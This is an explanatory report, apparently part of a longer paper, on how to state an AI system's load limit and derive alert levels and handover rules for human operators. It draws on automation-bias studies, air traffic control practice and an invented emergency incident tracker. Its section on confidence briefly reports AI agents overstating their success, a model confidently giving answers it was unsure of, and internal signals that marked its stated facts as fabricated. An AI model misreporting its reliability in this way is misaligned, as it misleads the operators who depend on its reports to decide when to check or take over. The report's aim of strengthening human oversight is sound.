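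Expertise and warnings only partly protect people from following wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a test in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced readers' fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites a chest X-ray study in which clinicians followed wrong advice even though they knew the system was unreliable.

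### False alarms and graded warnings

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when the event it detects is rare. Du and colleagues give the example of an airport scanner that detects 95% of threats and correctly clears 95% of safe bags. If one bag in 100 contains a threat, 10,000 bags produce 95 true alarms and 495 false ones, so only 16% of the alarms are true. A security officer who reads "95% accurate" on the label may expect nearly all the alarms to be true.

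People check alarms more often when more of them are false. In the drone experiment, 78% of the stronger detector's alarms were true, and students reported a threat without checking after 48% to 58% of them. With the weaker detector, 54% of alarms were true, and students did so after only 18% to 33%. The weaker detector also missed more threats, so false alarms may not be the only reason. Checking took little effort, and some students preferred it to the boring joystick task, so busy operators might ignore the alarms instead.

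A graded warning uses different signals for different levels of certainty, such as "caution" for a possible threat and "warning" for a probable one. Du and colleagues review studies in which people generally trusted and followed a signal more when it indicated greater certainty. But a graded display does not always improve decisions. In another study they cite, rings on a sonar display showed how likely a target was, but people did not get better at distinguishing targets from noise.

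Operators could easily mistake an alert at a load limit for a false alarm. If a model still gets 95% of batches right at its limit, an operator who checks each one will find nothing wrong 19 times out of 20. The alert is correct, because it reports a higher risk rather than an error, but operators need to know this beforehand or they may soon stop checking.

### How many systems one person can supervise

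Robotics researchers estimate this number from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to help it. While the person helps one robot, the others can work alone, so

number supervised ≈ 1 + neglect time / interaction time

If an agent works alone for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of help, one person can supervise about six agents (1 + 20/4). The operator helps each in turn and returns to the first after 24 minutes, just as it needs help again.

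This assumes perfect timing, but in practice several agents may need help at once, and some then have to wait. In the next table, the average times are the same, but both times vary at random, following exponential distributions.

| Agents supervised | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait before help begins |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 1.5 min |
| 4 | 60% | 2.6 min |
| 5 | 72% | 4.0 min |
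| 6 | 81% | 5.7 min |

With a 70% workload threshold, like the one EUROCONTROL has used for air traffic controllers, the operator could supervise four agents instead of six.

By the same formula, more load on the agents also means more load on the operator. If harder or more crowded work cuts the neglect time from 20 minutes to 8, the number of agents one operator can handle falls from six to three. An operator who still has six will keep each one waiting for about 12 minutes on average, and about four of the six will be stopped at any moment. The Waymo backlog arose in much the same way, when a blackout made many cars need help at once.

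Interaction time has to include time to understand the problem. If the operator in the example first needs 6 minutes to read what the agent has done, each interaction takes 10 minutes and the number falls to three, even if the agent is as reliable as before.

PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes a "pull-down effect", in which one unreliable drone lowers a person's trust in the whole group. Experienced pilots could tell the reliable drones from the unreliable ones. An operator who can't do this might waste time checking agents that are working well, so an interface should show which agent has exceeded its limit.

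### From cockpits to language-model agents

The order of events in a takeover is probably the same for AI agents as for cars. An engineer can stop a coding agent in a second but may need hours to understand its work. If the agent has changed 1,200 lines of code and the engineer can review 400 an hour, the review will take three hours. Takeover times measured in driving are therefore no guide to takeover times for such agents. Many agents can safely pause while a person catches up, unlike a car on a motorway or an agent handling emergency calls.

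Most takeover experiments also leave out silent failure. In Kuehn and colleagues' simulator, the car detected every situation it couldn't handle and alerted the driver. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes handover, in which a person takes over when a system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, from error detection, in which the person has to notice that something is wrong. When an overloaded language model gives a fluent wrong answer, a person has to detect the error before they can take over. The mammography test is closer to this situation than the driving studies, and even very experienced readers did badly in it.

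Gaube and colleagues write that the conditions for effective human oversight of AI are not yet understood, and that agents acting over many steps present new difficulties. Human workload has long been measured in air traffic control, but controllers don't yet have experience supervising automated decisions. According to Carvell and colleagues, they use tools that predict conflicts, but no system in operation makes decisions for them to supervise.

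None of these experiments gave people a load limit for a language model and then varied the load. A direct test could use the invoice model from the earlier example. One group of clerks would know only the model's average accuracy, a second would know its accuracy at each batch size, and a third would also see a warning whenever a batch exceeded the limit. All three would receive the same mix of small and large batches, with enough time to check only some of the invoices. The test would compare how many errors each group caught for the same amount of checking, because a group that checked more invoices would catch more errors even if it hadn't learned when to distrust the model.

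## How to state a load limit and turn it into a handover rule

Operators who know only that a system can handle 30 items still can't tell when to step in. The load may keep growing while they take over, and they may not be able to handle 30 items themselves. A handover rule must also account for how fast the load is growing, how long the takeover takes and how many items the person can handle. It also needs a warning signal, and the model's own confidence is a poor one.

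### What a load statement contains

The table shows a load statement for an invented system, with invented numbers. The system reads call notes and radio messages in an emergency control room and keeps a list of open incidents.

| Entry | Invented incident tracker |
|---|---|
| Unit of load | One open incident |
| Task | Show the current status, location and crew of every open incident |
| Success rate | 99% of list entries fully correct |
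| Limit and uncertainty | 34 incidents (95% interval 30–38) |
| Beyond the limit | About 95% of entries correct at 40 incidents, 80% at 50 |
| Typical error | An old status stays on the list after an update; silent |
| Interacting loads | Limit falls to 20 incidents (17–23) if they average more than ten updates each |
| Version and settings | Version 3.1, medium reasoning effort, standard prompt, tested October 2026 |
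| Advised action | At the alert, prepare to give a dispatcher ten incidents from one district, and divert non-urgent calls |

The 99% applies to single entries. If errors are independent, a list of 30 incidents is completely correct only 74% of the time.

An operator who knows the typical error knows what to check. With this tracker, a dispatcher would compare each status with the latest radio message. The operator also needs to know how often the error occurs. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, MiniMax M2 invented answers to 6.7% of the questions that tested for fabrication at 32K tokens and 8.5% at 128K. Llama 3.3 70B invented answers to 41.7% and 53.9%. Both models got worse with length, but Llama invented answers too often to be relied on at either length.

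Errors also differ in severity. Kutomanov cites a study by Laban and colleagues in which models made long sequences of edits to documents. Rare but severe failures caused about 80% of the damage, so someone supervising that work should look for ruined sections before small mistakes.

Kutomanov's model passports already contain most of the entries in the table. But they list capacity as the load at which the model succeeds 50% of the time, and they don't include advice on what to do.

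### From the limit to an alert

The alert has to come early enough for the person to be ready before the load reaches the limit. If the load grows by *g* items a minute and takeover takes *T* minutes, an alert at *A* items means that the person is ready when the load is *A* + *gT*. To keep this at or below the limit *L*, the alert belongs at

*A* = *L* − *gT*

The operator should set *L* to the lower bound of the limit, which is 30 for the incident tracker. Incidents grow by 2 a minute and a takeover takes 3 minutes, so the alert should be set at 24. Using the best estimate of 34 would put the alert at 28. If the true limit were 30, the tracker would be overloaded for the last two minutes of the takeover.

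| Growth per minute | Alert if takeover takes 1 minute | 3 minutes | 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 27 | 25 |
| 2 | 28 | 24 | 20 |
| 5 | 25 | 15 | 5 |
| 10 | 20 | 0 | Impossible |

In the last case, 50 incidents would arrive during the takeover, so no alert could come early enough. Either a person would have to work alongside the tracker from the start, or the control room would have to limit how many incidents it accepts.

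Growth and takeover time both vary, and planning for the average of either is too optimistic. *T* should therefore be a time that nearly all operators can meet. If incidents arrive at random, averaging 2 a minute, and none closes in the meantime, more than six will arrive within three minutes about 39% of the time. To keep the risk of exceeding 30 below 5%, the control room would have to allow for ten arrivals and set the alert at 20. The alert at 24 is early enough only if 2 a minute is the fastest growth the control room expects, rather than the average.

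A forecast can give much more notice. *Monitor Alert Parameter*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's instructions for its sector alerts, requires traffic managers to look at least an hour ahead and recommends 1.5 to 2.5 hours. They can do this because airlines plan flights in advance. An emergency control room can't predict its load that far ahead, but a company that processes invoices usually knows its load will rise at the end of the quarter.

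Alerts can also switch on and off repeatedly. *A New Approach to Monitoring and Alerting Congestion in Airspace Sectors* (Gilbo, Smith and McKinney, 2014) explains that the FAA's software raised an alert for any 15-minute interval in which predicted demand exceeded the sector's number. A single busy minute could switch an alert on, and the next forecast could switch it off. The incident tracker would have the same problem with a load that hovered around 24. One remedy is to switch the alert on at 24 and off only when the load falls below 20.

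### The person's own limit

Suppose a dispatcher can keep track of only 15 incidents. A full handover at 24 incidents then fails, because there are 30 by the time the dispatcher is ready.

For a full handover, the load at the end of the takeover must not exceed the person's limit *H* either:

*A* = min(*L*, *H*) − *gT*

In the example, this puts the alert at 9 incidents (15 − 6). But an earlier alert solves the problem only if the number of incidents is about to stop growing. Otherwise the dispatcher takes over 15 incidents and gets a sixteenth half a minute later.

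The control room could hand over part of the work instead of all of it. If the dispatcher takes ten of the 30 incidents and the tracker keeps 20, together they have room for 15 more, which is seven and a half minutes of growth. The dispatcher should take incidents that share no crews with the rest, such as those in one district, because otherwise the dispatcher and the tracker both have to follow the same ambulances.

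Transferring some of the calls delays an overload but doesn't prevent it on its own. If sending non-urgent calls to another centre halves the growth in load, the same spare capacity lasts 15 minutes, which may be enough time for a second dispatcher to arrive.

An outage needs a separate plan, since a gradual transfer assumes that the tracker keeps working. If it crashes with 24 incidents open, the dispatcher gets all of them at once. A control room that lets the tracker handle up to 30 incidents therefore needs two dispatchers available at all times and a copy of the incident list that survives a crash.

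### When a handover pays

A handover is worthwhile when the expected cost of the system's errors exceeds the expected cost of the person's errors plus the cost of the transfer:

*C*(system) > *C*(person) + *C*(transfer)

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, developed a similar rule for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The rule depends on how often failures occur, how often each side misses one or raises a false alarm, and how good or bad each outcome is. For a handover in the middle of a job, the rule would also need to account for the effects of the transfer, such as the delay while the person reads the list.

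The next table applies the comparison to the incident tracker, with invented error rates for the tracker and the dispatcher.

| Open incidents | Wrong entries, tracker alone | Wrong entries, dispatcher alone | Wrong entries, dispatcher takes ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 30 | 0.21 | 9 | 0.14 |
| 40 | 2 | 20 | 0.31 |
| 50 | 10 | 35 | 2.1 |

If we count the transfer itself as one wrong entry, a full handover never reduces the total number of errors at these loads. Even at 50 incidents, where the tracker is far beyond its limit, the dispatcher alone would make more than three times as many errors. Transferring ten incidents reduces the total from 2 to 1.31 at a load of 40, but raises it from 0.21 to 1.14 at a load of 30.

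The comparison should use the load expected after the transfer. If the dispatcher expects the surge to reach 40, it makes sense to prepare when the load is 24 and take over ten incidents by the time it reaches 30. If the surge is likely to stop at 30, the dispatcher can get ready and wait.

The harm from a wrong entry or a transfer also depends on the incident. At 30, the partial transfer prevents only 0.07 wrong entries, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong entry does more than about 14 times as much harm as the transfer. That could well be true for a cardiac arrest but is unlikely for a blocked driveway.

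### Live warning signals

An operator could watch the load itself, the queue, the results of test questions or the model's confidence.

| Signal | When it warns | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| External load meter | Before errors begin, if the limit is right | Kinds of load that nobody counts |
| Length of the queue | As delays build up | Wrong answers that arrive on time |
| Checks on known answers | After errors begin | Small falls in accuracy |
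| Model's own confidence | Sometimes, when errors become more likely | Confident errors |

The load meter should be ordinary software outside the model, because models count less accurately under load. The meter works only for the kinds of load it counts, so if it counts incidents but not updates, the tracker could fail at 20 incidents without an alert.

A growing queue is a sign that answers will be late, whether they come from a crowded server or overloaded human assistants. But the queue will stay short if a model answers quickly and wrongly, so its length doesn't show whether the answers are correct.

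Checks against known answers measure accuracy directly, but a few checks can reliably detect only a large drop. Ten independent checks will find at least one error 89% of the time if 20% of the tracker's entries are wrong, but only 40% of the time if 5% are wrong.

Test items also add to the load. Adding ten invented incidents to a list of 30 would raise the load to 40 and could cause the errors they were meant to detect. Asking crews by radio to confirm a few real entries avoids this, though it takes their time. It is probably best to use the load meter to trigger the alert and the checks to find out whether the limit is still right.

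### Whether confidence falls as load rises

Confidence would be the most convenient signal, because it needs no measured limit. To be useful, it would have to fall about as much as accuracy does as load rises, and be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that confidence sometimes falls, but rarely meets both conditions well enough for an operator to rely on it.

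The most encouraging evidence comes from *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026), which added unrelated documents, old chats or misleading passages to questions from 11 datasets. With misleading passages, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 48.0. As the added material accumulated, the models' next-token probabilities became more spread out, a sign of lower confidence.

Software can use this signal only if it has access to those probabilities. A model's stated confidence can be very different from the confidence implied by its probabilities. On a hard multiple-choice test in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), stated confidence averaged 25 to 60 percentage points higher. The main models in that test answered 16% to 29% of questions correctly, so stronger models may have a smaller gap.

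*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) came closer to a load test. Six open models received pairs of words in which either the researchers or the model had supplied the second word. The models then had to identify who had supplied it and rate their confidence from 1 to 6. When the question came right after each pair, confidence was higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. When it came after a whole block of pairs, average confidence in correct and wrong answers differed by only 0.001 points.

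Lengthening these sessions from 20 to 40 exchanges lowered confidence slightly, but confidence still didn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The loss of separation can't be attributed to load alone, because the block design added a delay as well as more pairs. All six models belong to the older Gemma 3 and Llama families.

In long answers, a model's confidence may show roughly where the errors are. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks such as multiplying matrices, where a program could check every number in the answer. Confidence was more useful for telling good lines from bad ones than for finding the wrong number within a line. Reasoning made the answers more accurate but made confidence worse at ranking them.

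Agents can become more overconfident as they work. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave ten models coding tasks with up to 70 tool calls and asked them after each call how likely they were to succeed. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. This isn't a pure test of load, because a longer session also gives the agent more evidence about the task, but that evidence should have made its estimates better.

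Operators can get more realistic estimates of an agent's success by changing how they ask for them. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents running on Gemini predicted a 77% success rate after finishing their work, but the actual rate was 22%. Telling agents to look for bugs tended to give the most realistic estimates, although the agents remained overconfident.

Experiments on difficulty show a similar pattern. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to guess a person's age at death and rate the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. For the narrowest range, average confidence was 34.2%, but the actual chance was 9.6%. On the easiest questions, the models tended to be underconfident. Their confidence fell as the questions got harder, but not by enough. If load has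 the same effect, an operator who waits for low confidence will step in too late.

*How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested vision models on images with added fog. In thick fog, two small models were right 22% and 26% of the time, while their average stated confidence ranged from 73% to 99%, depending on how the researchers asked. For some models, an option to decline because the image was unclear worked better than a plain "I don't know". A similar option for load might be "too many incidents to be sure", but someone would have to test whether models use it at the right time.

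A company also can't reuse one model's confidence threshold for another. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on guessing an author's age. For five of them, more confident answers were no more likely to be right. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so a confidence score mostly reflected which model produced it.

Newer models still have this problem. Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. Yet the model scored almost perfectly on an overconfidence test that required it to read the documentation before running an unfamiliar command. Good behaviour in one situation is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour in another. Neither result comes from a test that varied load.

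The same system card describes a signal that customers can't see. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text, mostly on an early version of Opus 5 and on conversations already flagged as concerning. In some cases where the model invented facts, the resulting text described them as fabricated. A developer might be able to build a warning from this signal, if it also works under load and doesn't raise too many false alarms. For now, low confidence is a good reason to check an answer, but high confidence isn't a good reason to skip the check.

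### Objections to publishing a limit

Load limits go out of date quickly, because a developer may have a new model ready to sell by the time it has carefully measured the limits of the last one. Anthropic (2026) published its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, and the card for Opus 5 followed 45 days later. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of a later release, notes that such cards are now frequent.

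After a model is updated, the old load limit still helps customers who stay with the old version, but others might wrongly apply it to the new one. A load statement therefore has to name the exact version and settings it covers, and expire when either changes. Until someone has tested the new version, operators can start with small loads and increase them only after checking the work and finding it correct.

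A load limit measured in a laboratory can also mislead in use, and tests under light load tend to overstate a model's performance. Air traffic control has had a related problem. Afshar (2016) reports criticism that the FAA's method for setting alert values was too simple and that some values did not match the point at which traffic exceeded a sector's capacity. The FAA later began to replace its formula based on flight times with one based on controllers' workload, according to the FAA's *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters*.

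The FAA also lets local staff adjust the values, for example during storms. For every red alert, staff record the time, their analysis, any action and the staffing, and keep the record for 45 days. If alerts recur in the same sector at the same time of day, they look for a lasting remedy, such as redesigning the sector. A company that uses AI could keep the same kind of log. It should lower the alert threshold at once if checks find errors at 20 incidents, but if they find none at 30, it needs many more checks before raising the threshold. An untested laboratory limit may be worse than none if operators stop checking whenever the load is below it.

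Developers will be tempted to test the kinds of load that their models handle best. A model that can include thousands of required words may still break one of 80 mixed rules, and its developer could publish only the first result. Developers already leave out other unflattering or inconvenient measurements. The GPT-4 report showed how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) lists later reports on models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, Claude 3 to 4.6 and Gemini 1.5 to 3 Pro, and none includes such a measurement.

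A standard form could reduce this problem by listing the main kinds of load and requiring either a result or the words "not tested" for each. Developers could still train their models for the standard tests, so outside testers would need new test material. Even without a standard, large customers can ask for the results before they sign a contract.

A published limit could also help an attacker. If the control room already has 20 open incidents, ten false calls would bring the tracker to 30. But if anyone can use the model, secrecy would mainly hide the limit from honest operators, because an attacker can measure it too, for only a few dollars if the model is small.

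The objection is stronger for the control room, because outsiders can't easily test its tracker or find out how many incidents a dispatcher can manage. The developer can publish the model's general load curves while the control room shares its alert level and staffing only with its staff and regulators, though the public then can't check whether the alert level is sensible. The control room also needs protection that works even if the numbers leak, such as a way to group repeated calls from the same source.

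### Who should state what

No single party has all the information needed to write a handover rule. The developer can run thousands of tests but doesn't know how fast calls arrive in a particular city. The control room knows its calls and staff but would struggle to measure a load curve.

| Party | What it should state |
|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Load curves for common kinds of load, typical errors, version and settings, and what it has not tested |
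| Company that builds the tracker | The limit for the real task, with its own prompts and tools, and what the tracker does when it is full |
| Control room, as deployer | Growth of the load, takeover time, the dispatcher's limit, the alert level and the action to take |

The developer and the builder should both announce changes to the model or its settings, and the control room should record which version it is using. Otherwise, an update could make the alert level wrong without anyone noticing. The control room has to set the alert level, since it depends on how the load grows and on the dispatchers. EU law will make the builder responsible for part of this information if the system counts as high-risk.

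The control room also has to divide the work among its staff. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between people who correct individual outputs as they appear, those who look for patterns over time and improve the system, and those who enforce the rules. In the example, a dispatcher would respond to the alert, an engineer would use the log to adjust the alert, and a compliance officer would make sure someone had tested the current version.

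Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it. The dispatcher therefore needs the authority to divert calls when the alert sounds, without waiting for a manager's approval. If approval takes two minutes, the takeover takes five minutes instead of three, so the alert has to sound at 20 incidents instead of 24.
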